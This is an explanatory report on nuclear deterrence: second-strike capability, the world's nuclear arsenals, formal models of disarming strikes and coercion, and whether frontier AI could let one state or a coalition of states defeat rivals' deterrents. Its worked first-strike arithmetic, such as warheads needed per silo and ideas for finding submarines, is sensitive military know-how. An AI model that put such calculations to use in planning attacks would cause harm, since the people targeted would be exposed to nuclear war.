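# Nuclear deterrence, AI-enabled power and coalitions of states against outsiders

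## What it means to disarm or dominate a nuclear-armed state

Nuclear deterrence is the use of nuclear weapons to prevent an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Nine states practise it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom), but not India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

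Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with damage the attacker would not accept. A state that keeps all its bombs at one airfield lacks this capability, because a rival could destroy the airfield first without facing nuclear retaliation. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, called second-strike capability the cornerstone of deterrence in an interview with the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. When two rivals both have it, each can destroy the other no matter who shoots first, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction.

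No fixed amount of damage counts as unacceptable, and the force needed to inflict it can be small beside the attacker's own arsenal. Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). A state can also have a second-strike capability against one adversary but not another. In the 1980s China could retaliate against Soviet cities and judged that sufficient, though it had almost no means of retaliating against the United States. As late as 2019 most of its roughly 290 warheads were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. North Korea may be in a similar position now. It has tested intercontinental missiles, but there is no public evidence that it has an operational warhead for them, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter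 of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook.

A disarming strike destroys a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them, so that the attacker escapes retaliation. The older literature calls this a counterforce first strike, or a "splendid" first strike if it destroys all of those forces. Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who took part in the same interview, add two other ways to defeat a retaliatory strike. The attacker could disable the command and communications networks that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences capable of stopping the retaliation. A sensible attacker would presumably combine all three, using the defences to intercept missiles that survived the first strike.

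An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear-armed state has very little margin for error. Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single surviving submarine would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory. That number looks high for an ordinary patrol. Kristensen and Korda estimate that American submarines carry four or five warheads per missile, or 80 to 100 on a boat with 20 missiles, but the lower figure hardly changes the conclusion.

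Even without hiding its missiles, a defender can launch on warning, which means firing them after its sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. The attacker then hits empty silos. This policy risks starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, so Russia and the United States look for confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor before authorising a launch. China appears to be building a similar system. The US Defense Department reports that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of its launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

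### How nuclear forces survive

The simplest way to protect a nuclear missile is to put it in a hardened silo, an underground concrete launch tube that only a close and powerful explosion will destroy. But a silo cannot move, and satellites can photograph it. Most of the larger nuclear powers can put several warheads on one missile and send them to separate targets, so one attacking missile can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. If those missiles also carry several warheads each, the attacker can destroy far more warheads than it uses by going first, which gives the defender a strong reason to fire early in a crisis. The United States has cut each of its 400 silo-based missiles to one warhead, which makes them less attractive targets because an attacker must use at least one warhead to destroy each missile. Russia still has 40 heavy SS-18 missiles that can carry up to ten warheads each.

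Another solution is to move the missiles often. Russia and China carry some of their intercontinental missiles on large trucks, which can hide under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. The United States has no intercontinental missiles on trucks. Winter-Levy gives a political reason, that Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles on their highways.

Submarines are the hardest to find. They can stay submerged for months in an ocean of tens of millions of square miles, and radar barely penetrates seawater, so searchers must rely mostly on sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and it arrives distorted and mixed with noise from the sea and commercial shipping. Engineers design propellers, hulls and machinery to make as little noise as possible. Nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. Whether AI could detect them by combining data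 from many sensors is disputed.

A submarine force can still have few boats at sea. Britain relies solely on submarines for its nuclear deterrent and has four. One is in overhaul at any given time, and normally one is at sea, carrying about 40 warheads. Maintenance delays have lengthened patrols from 60–70 days in the 1970s to a reported 150–200 days in recent years.

Bombers can scatter to other airfields or take off on warning, but they are easy targets on the ground. In 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers, leaving Russia with about 60 of its fleet of 67. Russia spread many of its aircraft over additional bases that year.

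Some states protect their weapons partly by keeping them in storage, apart from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them. Pakistan does this, China and India do it for nearly all their warheads, and analysts assume Israel does too. Storage lowers the risk of an accident or an unauthorised launch. But a second strike then depends on the storage sites surviving and on crews having time to fit the warheads to the missiles.

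North Korea, with a small arsenal and no operational missile submarines, relies on threatening to use nuclear weapons first. In Sukin and Mukherjee's roundtable, *Navigating the New Nuclear Map*, Do Young Lee quotes a 2022 law that permits nuclear use if the government judges that an attack on its leadership or nuclear command, even a non-nuclear one, is near. An attacker therefore risks a nuclear strike if North Korea detects its preparations. The law also makes it much more dangerous for North Korea to mistake a military exercise for preparations to attack.

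### The nine arsenals

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads (those on missiles or at bases with operational forces) were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

| State | Stockpile | Deployed | What carries the weapons |
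|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 intercontinental missiles in silos and on trucks; 13 submarines; 60 bombers; many shorter-range systems |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 intercontinental missiles in silos; 14 submarines; 65 bombers; fighter aircraft in Europe |
| China | 620 | 34 | About 340 silos, many still without missiles; 132 truck-borne intercontinental launchers; shorter-range missiles; 6 submarines; 20 bombers |
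| France | 290 | 280 | 4 submarines; 50 fighter aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 4 submarines |
| India | 190 | 12 | 88 land-based launchers; 48 aircraft; 3 submarines |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 126 land-based launchers; 36 aircraft |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | 50 land-based missiles; about 50 aircraft; probably cruise missiles on 5 diesel-electric submarines |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Land-based missiles, in uncertain numbers |

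These figures are less certain than they look. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), published by the Federation of American Scientists, gives almost the same ones. Its text counts 3,912 deployed warheads instead of SIPRI's 4,012 because it leaves out about 100 American bombs in Europe. But the same analysts lead both counts, so the agreement is not an independent check. They work from government statements, satellite images, estimates of how much plutonium and enriched uranium each state has made, and private conversations with officials. They lost a good source in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired without a successor and its declarations of deployed weapons ended.

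China's warhead total illustrates the difficulty. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) could reproduce the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 warheads from the forces they could observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. American projections have been far too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have over 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon's estimate of the stockpile was still in the low 200s.

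The purpose of China's build-up matters more here than its exact size. Some American officials believe that China wants parity with the United States, or a force with which to coerce its neighbours. Zhang, working from Chinese-language sources, argues that Beijing feared for the survival of its small force once the United States became its main adversary and improved both its missile defences and its ability to strike nuclear forces. The numbers fit Zhang's reading fairly well. The Pentagon once projected that China would have 1,500 warheads by 2035, a figure it has since dropped from its reports. Even that would be less than half the present American stockpile, and China's roughly 320 new silos add to the targets an attacker would have to destroy. Motives are hard to prove, and a force built to survive can also be used to threaten. Still, if Zhang is right, a state that doubts its ability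 to retaliate after a first strike will expand its arsenal rather than wait to be disarmed.

### Three ways to disempower a state

Disempowering a state means removing its ability to resist or bargain. The most obvious way to do this is to destroy its nuclear weapons or make them useless, but there are other ways.

A rival could instead leave the state its weapons and coerce it with sanctions, blockade, sabotage or the threat of conventional war. Winter-Levy, following the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, argues that nuclear weapons turn such contests into tests of nerve, in which the side that cares more about the outcome can beat a more powerful one. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet there are real limits to what Washington can make Moscow do. The limits are firmest when territory or the survival of the regime is at stake, because a nuclear threat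 is easiest to believe then. Hardly anyone would believe a threat of nuclear war over a tariff or a lost ally, so a patient rival might make many gains of that size, one after another.

A rival could also dominate the state by outgrowing it. The rival's economy and technology might pull so far ahead that it sets the terms of trade, wins over the state's allies and controls whatever new resources matter. The state would keep all its warheads and could still make an invasion suicidal, but without an invasion, a slow decline gives it no clear act to retaliate against and no obvious moment to do so. A government that sees the decline coming might start a preventive war to stop the rival from becoming stronger, or threaten one while the threat still carries weight.

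Destroying a rival's nuclear weapons is the only route that requires defeating its second strike. Coercing or outgrowing the rival avoids that requirement and can lead to subnuclear dominance, which is superiority that lets a state broadly subdue rivals without cancelling their nuclear deterrent. The routes can also combine. A state that has outgrown its rival many times over can afford sensors and interceptors on a scale the rival cannot match, so a disarming strike that was hopeless at the start may no longer be.

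AI has made these old distinctions urgent because it might give one state an unusually large lead unusually quickly. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train and run them on compute, meaning chips and data centres, which is expensive and concentrated enough for governments to try to control who gets it. Superintelligence would be AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including weapons research and military planning. A state that had it well before anyone else might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to keep getting the outcomes it wants over all rivals.

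Lalwani and Winter-Levy think that whether a state could use such a lead to disempower a nuclear-armed rival depends largely on the rival's second-strike capability. As long as deterrence holds, they argue, even very large economic and military advantages from AI will not necessarily let one state dominate another completely. If AI breaks deterrence, the state with the AI lead could become unrivalled. This argument is persuasive about conquest but less so about outgrowth, because one state can far outgrow another without anyone testing the deterrent.

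Instead of fighting over the lead, the strongest states might form a coalition, with or without a treaty, and use their combined power to stop outsiders from acquiring what the members already have. No member would need to be able to disarm another. This raises the question of whether several states together can do to outsiders what none of them could do alone.

Evidence on both questions comes from theory, engineering calculations, the historical record, current government policy, draft agreements, and wargames and other experiments. There has been no direct test, because no state has ever tried to disarm a nuclear-armed rival by force. The nearest recent case among nuclear powers is the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, which Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes as a rare conventional clash between such states. India struck Pakistani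 air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, but it used conventional weapons, and both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional.

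## Deterrence theory: why a nuclear state is hard to disarm

Before nuclear weapons, an army usually could not inflict its worst harm on the enemy's people until it had won the war, because enemy troops protected them. Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that with nuclear weapons victory no longer has to come first. A state can now devastate an enemy it has not defeated, so military victory no longer protects the winner. Jervis summarized the usual conclusion that neither superpower could protect itself in an all-out war, so no one could win.

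Schelling argued that mutual deterrence is stable only if each side can still retaliate after being struck first. He compared the alternative to two gunfighters in a Western town. Either can kill the other, but usually only the slower one dies. Similarly, if a surprise attack could destroy one side's nuclear weapons, the other side has a reason to strike first. Whether it does depends on how likely the attack is to succeed and what the attacker would lose if it failed.

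### The decision to strike

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets out the choice in a few lines of algebra, as a contrast to the race to build advanced AI. Let p be the probability that a strike destroys all the rival's nuclear forces before they can retaliate. V is the value of the prize, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the cost of mounting the attack. Striking pays only if

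pV > (1 − p)D + I

so the prize must be worth more than a threshold:

V* = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

Suppose that I is 1 and D is 1,000, in whatever units the attacker uses to value the prize.

| Chance of complete success (p) | Expected damage from retaliation | Smallest prize worth a strike (V*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 1,002 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 112 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 54 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 2 |

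If a disarming strike has an even chance of success, the prize must be worth slightly more than the damage from retaliation to justify the attempt. At 99%, it need only be worth about a ninetieth as much. Raising the chance of success from 95% to 99% cuts the required prize by about four-fifths.

By the same inequality, an attacker's confidence p must exceed (D + I)/(D + V) for a given prize. That threshold is 91% for a prize of 100 and about 50% for a prize of 1,000. An attacker that expects lasting dominance over the world could therefore accept much worse odds than one that wants a province.

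These numbers are invented, and the example makes some strong assumptions: the attacker cares only about average outcomes, the strike either succeeds completely or brings the full retaliation, and waiting costs nothing. In reality, a strike can partly fail, and one surviving submarine would do less damage than half an arsenal. But the first few warheads may account for most of D, and neither the attacker nor the defender can be sure of its value. Boyd (2016) quotes McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, who thought any government would see in advance that losing even one city to one hydrogen bomb was a "catastrophic blunder". Others thought deterrence might require the threat of greater losses. Payne (2016) quotes an academic who wondered in 1961 whether the Soviets would fear losing ten cities or fifty, and who could only guess that the answer was closer to ten.

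Nobody can measure p before the attack, either. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty, and asks whether the president would believe it. A president who thought there was a 5% chance that the system was wrong would need a prize of 54, even if everything else about the attack was sure to work.

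Leaders sometimes miscalculate, which is an obvious objection to a theory built on calculation. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes how Russia's leaders in 1904 felt almost certain of beating Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence but could not correct the Russians. They had no reason to take its word, and explaining its plan would have made winning harder. Nuclear states have a similar problem. A government cannot reveal where its submarines are to prove that they are well hidden, and a rival that has learned to find them will keep quiet so that the defender does not adapt. The defender may then see no need to warn an overconfident attacker. States can protect themselves by keeping several kinds of force, so that an attacker's mistake about one of them does not make the whole strike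 look safe.

### Would the victim retaliate?

The inequality also assumes that a state with surviving weapons will use them, which is not obvious. Schelling pointed out that killing a hundred million people afterwards does nothing to stop the attack that provoked it. Surrender looks even more sensible if the attacker has hit only military targets and is holding the victim's cities hostage, because the victim still has most of its people to lose. In 1962 Robert McNamara, then US defense secretary, proposed a strategy roughly like this attacker's, to give the enemy a reason to spare American cities.

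To allow for this, we can multiply D by the chance that the victim retaliates. If the attacker puts that chance at 10%, the required prize falls from 1,002 to 102 at even odds, and from 54 to about 6 when p is 0.95. The objection is therefore serious, but the attacker would be risking its own cities on the restraint of people it had just attacked with nuclear weapons. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, Schelling notes that people expect armed forces to defend their homeland even when the effort is futile. He gives the example of Churchill saying the British would fight on the beaches, which nobody thought depended on a calculation of whether fighting was worthwhile.

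A state can reduce the attacker's hopes further by making retaliation as automatic as possible. Schelling calls this an acute dilemma because it takes a fateful decision away from the state's leaders.

### The cost of waiting

An attacker may also fear that its rival will strike first. Suppose it believes that waiting carries a 4% chance of a strike that would do damage of 1,000. The expected damage from waiting is then 40, and at p = 0.95 the required prize falls from 54 to about 12. The rival may be making the same calculation, and each side's fear adds to the other's. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

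Fearon compares the two states to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. No peaceful settlement holds if the advantage of attacking first is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. For example, if a state wins 90% of the time when it attacks first and 10% when it is attacked, the advantage is 80 percentage points, so the combined costs of war must exceed 80% of what is at stake to keep the peace.

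First-strike advantages alone probably start few wars. Fearon notes that European leaders in 1914 thought striking first was a great advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons before that July. The formal theorist Robert Powell has argued that rational adversaries would not fall into a spiral of mutual fear. First-strike advantages more plausibly make other disputes harder to settle. Most of the problem disappears when both sides have forces that can survive a first strike, because going first gains little and the damage from war would far outweigh any likely gain.

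### Why coercion has a ceiling

Schelling distinguishes brute force from coercion. An attacker can destroy a missile silo by brute force, without its owner's cooperation. But to coerce a government into giving up a province or changing its foreign policy, the attacker has to influence that government's choice, usually by threatening pain. A state that cannot disarm a nuclear rival may still try to coerce it, but the rival can threaten pain in return.

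Neither government wants to start a nuclear war, but each can raise the danger of one, for example by putting forces on alert, and wait for the other to back down. The outcome then depends on the balance of resolve, meaning which side will run the greater risk rather than concede.

A state with more at stake should accept a higher risk of nuclear war. If it values the thing in dispute at S and nuclear war would do it damage D, it should stand firm as long as the chance of war is below S/(S + D). Suppose D is 1,000 for both sides. A challenger that values its demand at 10 should accept a risk of up to about 1%. A defender whose survival is at stake might value that at 1,000, in which case it should accept a risk of up to 50%. Wealth is not in the formula, so it helps the challenger only if it lowers the damage the challenger would suffer, raises the damage to the defender, or changes what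 the dispute is worth to either. This explains the ceiling on coercion that Winter-Levy describes between the United States and Russia.

Some strategists think a superior arsenal raises the ceiling on the risk a state should accept. The formula above supports them in principle. If a state could use first strikes and missile defences to cut its own losses from 1,000 to 200, the risk it should accept over a stake of 100 would rise from 9% to 33%. The theorist Kenneth Waltz rejected this view. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of his arguments in The National Interest, quotes the claim that force comparisons are "irrelevant" when no state can launch a disarming attack with high confidence. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) also finds the logic and evidence for superiority seriously flawed. The disagreement is about D, the state's losses. If losing a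 single city is already unbearable, cutting losses from a hundred cities to twenty would make a state only slightly more willing to take risks.

Waltz overstated the case when he argued that nuclear weapons cancel the advantages of conventional superiority because any escalation risks a nuclear reply. Schelling observed that many territories are not worth a war, and a threat to fight over one of them can sound like a bluff. Berlin was the hard case in the Cold War. *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, a roundtable on Jervis's book, recalls that American planners had to ask what the president would do if Warsaw Pact forces destroyed an American division on the road to the city. Neither nuclear war nor retreat was an attractive option.

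Deterrence therefore leaves room for smaller wars. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. The more confident both sides are that neither will start a nuclear war, the safer a conventional war may seem. The Korean War killed tens of thousands of soldiers, but in Schelling's account the two sides observed strict limits, including no nuclear weapons, no Russian participation and no attacks on Chinese territory.

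### Accidents

Threats of retaliation cannot prevent an accidental nuclear war, because nobody decides to start one. If the chance of such a war were 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 40%. Nobody knows the true rate, but some measures that make retaliation more certain, such as launching on warning, presumably raise it.

Deterrence also depends partly on the possibility of losing control. A government that would never order a suicidal attack over a disputed border can still take steps that might lead to one. Winter-Levy says that Russia can respond to American pressure this way, with moves that raise the risk of escalation or a nuclear accident. If governments had perfect control of their forces, such threats would lose most of their effect, and a weaker state would find it harder to resist moderate demands. Making nuclear weapons safer is still worthwhile,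 but it may somewhat weaken deterrence over smaller stakes.

### Why a rival cannot simply buy disarmament

Coercion needs a promise as well as a threat. Schelling stresses that the victim must believe it can avoid the pain by complying, because otherwise it has no reason to comply. That promise is very hard to make when the demand is for disarmament.

Suppose two states are dividing benefits worth 100. With its deterrent, the weaker state can keep at least 40. The stronger state offers it 60 to disarm, which would leave both better off than if they fought. But once the weaker state has disarmed, the stronger could secure 90 by force or the threat of force. It would then accept no less than 90, so the most it can credibly promise the weaker state is 10, which is too little to persuade it to disarm.

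This is the commitment problem, in which two states may both prefer a bargain to fighting but fail to reach one because one of them will later have a reason to break it. The logic comes from Fearon and from Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). The problem can arise whenever no higher authority can enforce the deal, even if neither side is greedy or misunderstands the other. The usual remedy of rewarding good behaviour and punishing bad behaviour over many rounds does not work, because a state that has lost its independence may not get another round.

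Compensation given before a state disarms helps only if the stronger state cannot take it back. A third country could guarantee the deal, but if the violator has nuclear weapons, the guarantee depends on whether that country would risk nuclear war for another state.

Fearon gives the example of the Soviet Union's demand in 1939 for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. The Soviet Union then attacked, starting a costly war that both sides had wanted to avoid. A state with a secure second strike can refuse such a demand with much less fear of invasion.

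The stronger state might be able to bargain for the arsenal a little at a time. In another of Fearon's models, which Powell describes, two states bargain over territory that is a source of military strength. If each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, the weaker state keeps conceding territory and never fights. It may fight if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts the balance sharply. Powell finds that when fighting destroys a share of the benefits, this shift must be fairly large to make war certain.

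Nuclear arsenals have a drop of this kind. A state with 4,000 warheads can scrap half of them and still retaliate, but it loses that ability if it gives up the last forces that could survive an attack. One would expect states to trade away surplus warheads and stop well before that point. Moscow and Washington have done roughly this, scrapping tens of thousands of weapons between them while each kept enough to destroy the other.

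### When a state expects to lose its deterrent

The same problem arises if a state's deterrent is going to fail anyway, for example because a rival is building better sensors and missile defences. Even if the rival sincerely offers to leave the state alone, it can demand more once it is stronger, and the weakening state already knows this. The weakening state must choose between fighting while it still has some strength and accepting whatever terms it gets later.

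Fearon stresses that a state can rationally start a preventive war even if it does not expect anyone to attack it, because it fears the peace it will otherwise have to accept. If it could commit itself to fighting later rather than giving in, it would have less reason to fight now.

Powell works out how large the shift in power must be. Suppose that war destroys a fraction d of everything the two states are bargaining over, and that the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by an amount Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers war when

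Δ(1 − d) > d

When war destroys 10% of the benefits, a rise of just over 11 percentage points in the rival's chance of winning is enough. When it destroys a third, the rise must exceed 50 points. When it destroys half or more, no rise is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points.

That last case matters most for nuclear states, because a full nuclear war between two countries that could both retaliate would surely destroy more than half of what either cared about. If so, a state about to lose its deterrent should not start such a war, however bad its prospects. Powell's model may even understate the case for restraint, because it treats defeat as the loss of everything and allows no worse outcome.

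Wars that would do the declining state less damage are more worrying. It might use conventional weapons or sabotage against the rival's radars, factories or data centres while its nuclear forces still deterred large-scale retaliation. It would have a reason to act early, before those forces stopped deterring the rival. If the rival's nuclear weapons could not survive an attack, even a nuclear strike might seem an acceptable risk.

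Scholars disagree about how often such fears cause wars. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but Fearon also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who thinks the preventive motive is rarely enough by itself. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, which made them readier to gamble, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem contributes to a significant risk of war.

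A rising state can sometimes lower the danger by giving up part of its advantage. In older European diplomacy, other powers expected a state that gained territory to let them make compensating gains, and sometimes it did. The nuclear equivalent might be a limit on missile interceptors, low enough that the rival could still retaliate. The rival would need to be able to verify the limit and have enough warning to respond if the rising state broke it.

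### Several nuclear rivals

So far there have been only two states. In reality, an attacker that disarmed one rival would still have to deter the rest. Let R be the damage it expects from all the others as a result of its attack. The threshold becomes

V* = (I + (1 − p)D + R) / p

With the same costs as before, an attacker that is 99% sure of disarming its target needs a prize of 11 if no other state might respond. If one other nuclear state has a 5% chance of responding with damage of 1,000, the expected damage R is 50 and the required prize rises to about 62. With three such states, it rises to about 163. Small chances of outside intervention can therefore raise the required prize more than the remaining doubt about the strike does.

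R may still be low, because the attacker will doubt that a country would invite its own destruction to avenge a fallen neighbour. But the others might respond less drastically, by dispersing their missiles, building more, or forming an alliance. They would also have good reason to think they were next, because the attacker could not credibly promise to stop at one victim. Some might then switch to launching on warning, which would make a second disarming strike harder and an accidental war more likely. The attacker would also have to hold back enough nuclear forces to deter them all.

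It could instead try to disarm everyone at once. With eight rivals and an independent 99% chance of disarming each, it would have about a 92% chance of complete success. If a single surviving arsenal could inflict damage of 1,000, the prize would have to be worth about 85 to justify the attack. That is much more than the 11 required against one rival, but dominance over eight rivals should also be worth more, and the required prize per rival is slightly lower. Having more nuclear states therefore does not by itself make a simultaneous attack irrational. At 95% against each, the chance of complete success falls to 66% and the required prize rises to about 509, or 64 per rival.

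The chances may not be independent either. If a breakthrough made the oceans transparent, an attacker that could find one country's submarines could probably find other countries' submarines too. Rivals that rely on different kinds of force are harder to defeat with one invention.

This assumes that the other nuclear states oppose the attack, or at least might. If they agreed beforehand to stand aside, R would fall to almost nothing. If they joined in, they could also raise p by adding their own sensors and weapons. The target's safety would then depend partly on whether the others preferred to keep it as a counterweight or to share in the gains from removing it.

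## Calculations and engineering assessments: could AI make a disarming strike possible?

### How many weapons would survive

The attacker's chance of complete success, which the first-strike inequality takes as given, depends on how many targets there are and how reliably the attacker can destroy each one. Suppose a state has 100 missile launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the rest. On average one launcher survives, and the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all (0.99^100). If the chance against each launcher is 95%, an average of five survive and the chance of complete success falls to 0.6%. For a 90% chance of complete success, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher.

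These figures assume independent failures, but many problems would affect the whole attack at once. For example, the guidance software might have a flaw, or the enemy might learn of the attack and disperse its forces. In the extreme case, the whole attack works 99% of the time and fails totally 1% of the time. One launcher still survives on average, but the chance of complete success is now 99% instead of 37%, and a failure leaves all 100 launchers ready to fire. Correlated failures can therefore make a strike both more tempting and more dangerous. They also make the odds harder to estimate, because engineers can measure how often a missile misses by test-firing many of them, but cannot count flaws that nobody has noticed.

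The survival of warheads on a submarine is correlated, because they all survive or sink together. Suppose a defender has five submarines at sea with 80 warheads each, and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each boat. The attacker sinks all five 77% of the time. If the same 400 warheads were on 400 separate trucks, each with a 95% chance of being destroyed, some would almost certainly survive. An average of 20 warheads survive in both cases, but with submarines the most likely result is that none survive, and occasionally 80 or more do. A small submarine fleet gives the attacker few targets to find, but missing even one can decide the outcome.

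Most large nuclear powers have several kinds of nuclear force, and a disarming strike has to destroy all of them. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying all the silos, a 95% chance of destroying all the missile trucks and a 95% chance of destroying all the submarines, and these chances are independent, its chance of destroying all three forces is about 86%.

An attacker might accept a partly successful strike. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy describes a long-standing American policy of damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. Most academic theorists reject this view, as Waltz did.

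### Published calculations of a first strike

The best-known public calculation is in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (Lieber and Press, 2006). Lieber and Press ran a computer model of an American surprise attack on Russia, using standard unclassified formulas and ordinary assumptions about how often weapons miss or malfunction. In the model, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. It still destroyed them all when they assumed that American weapons were 20% less accurate, that American weapons were only 70% reliable, or that Russian silos were 50% harder. Their academic version, *The End of MAD?*, concluded that the United States was on the verge of nuclear primacy, meaning the ability to disarm its rivals with a first strike.

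This result depended largely on Russia's poor readiness. Its missile submarines made about two patrols a year, so all nine were usually in port. Its truck-mounted missiles rarely left their bases, and its radar network had a gap facing the Pacific. Lieber and Press thought that an attack on an alerted Russia would probably still fail, and that success was not guaranteed even against an unalerted one.

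China looked much weaker. It had 18 intercontinental missiles, all in fixed positions, with warheads in storage and fuel tanks empty. Fuelling took about two hours. Lieber and Press judged that the United States could disarm China even during a Chinese alert, and would probably remain able to for a decade or more.

Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, also found China vulnerable. In a simplified model of a nuclear exchange, China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010 was "far from assured". Wu concludes that China sets a very low bar for effective deterrence. Wu's earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), calls the underlying idea first-strike uncertainty. China does not need to be sure that it could retaliate, as long as the attacker cannot be confident of complete success. This fits the inequality, in which a 10% chance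 of failure is enough to rule out an attack for any ordinary prize. But the absence of an attack on China is weak evidence that its deterrent was working, because its rivals may not have wanted to attack anyway.

Lieber and Press returned to the subject in a 2017 study. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their Belfer Center brief on the study, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance now. To have a 99% chance of destroying one silo, an attacker would need 49 warheads at the 1985 rate but only two at the current rate. They concluded that a plausible strike could now eliminate as many as 200 silos.

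China has since built many more silos and now has about 340, besides its missile trucks and submarines. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected its deliverable warheads to double from about 350 to 700 within a few years. The table applies their 90% figure to the silos alone and treats each miss as independent.

| Warheads aimed at each silo | Total warheads used | Silos surviving on average | Chance of destroying all 340 |
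|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | 34 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 680 | 3.4 | 3% |
| 3 | 1,020 | 0.3 | 71% |
| 4 | 1,360 | 0.03 | 97% |

The United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads. Aiming four at each Chinese silo would use more than three-quarters of them, leaving about 400 for the country's missile trucks, submarines and bombers and for deterring Russia. Many of the silos are still empty, but an attacker that does not know which are empty has to target them all.

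The 2006 forecast for China therefore held for only about a decade. Defense Priorities (2022), an American think tank, sees the build-up much as Zhang does, as an effort to secure a second strike and avoid American coercion, especially over Taiwan. Lieber and Press also thought Russia might have as few as 150 intercontinental missiles by 2010, but it has 324 today. Their calculations show that a nuclear power can become vulnerable through neglect, though a rich one can recover if it has a decade, as China did. A rival might not have that long to respond to a large lead in AI.

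### Finding and destroying the forces

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could bring back the danger of a disarming strike. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks cost has done more than physics to prevent such strikes, and that AI could lower it. Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, examines the technologies. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive, mainly because the attacker has to succeed at everything at once while the defender has many cheap ways to interfere.

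AI would help an attacker least against silos, since their locations are already known. It might improve missile guidance enough for much smaller warheads to destroy them, which would matter mostly for politics. Pimpale cites a 1986 study estimating that an attack on American silos would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people by blast and 2.2 to 14.9 million by fallout. Pimpale thinks very accurate small warheads might reduce the toll to tens of thousands, which a government might find easier to contemplate. The victim could still fire its silo-based missiles on warning. Pimpale responds that missiles launched from nearby could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need 15 or more to assess the warning and order a launch. Launching from nearby would not help against a state that had shortened its procedures because it expected such an attack.

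Submarines are the harder problem. An AI system could combine faint signals from many sources, including sonar, magnetic sensors that respond to steel hulls, and radar satellites that might pick up a submarine's surface wake. Pimpale also suggests satellites carrying lasers, which might detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and a fleet of underwater drones to follow each boat once a satellite has spotted it.

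Winter-Levy doubts this would work. Underwater drones have poor endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances, so covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. An attacker would have to put some sensors in waters where the defender could sabotage them. The defender could also jam signals, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers to create false contacts.

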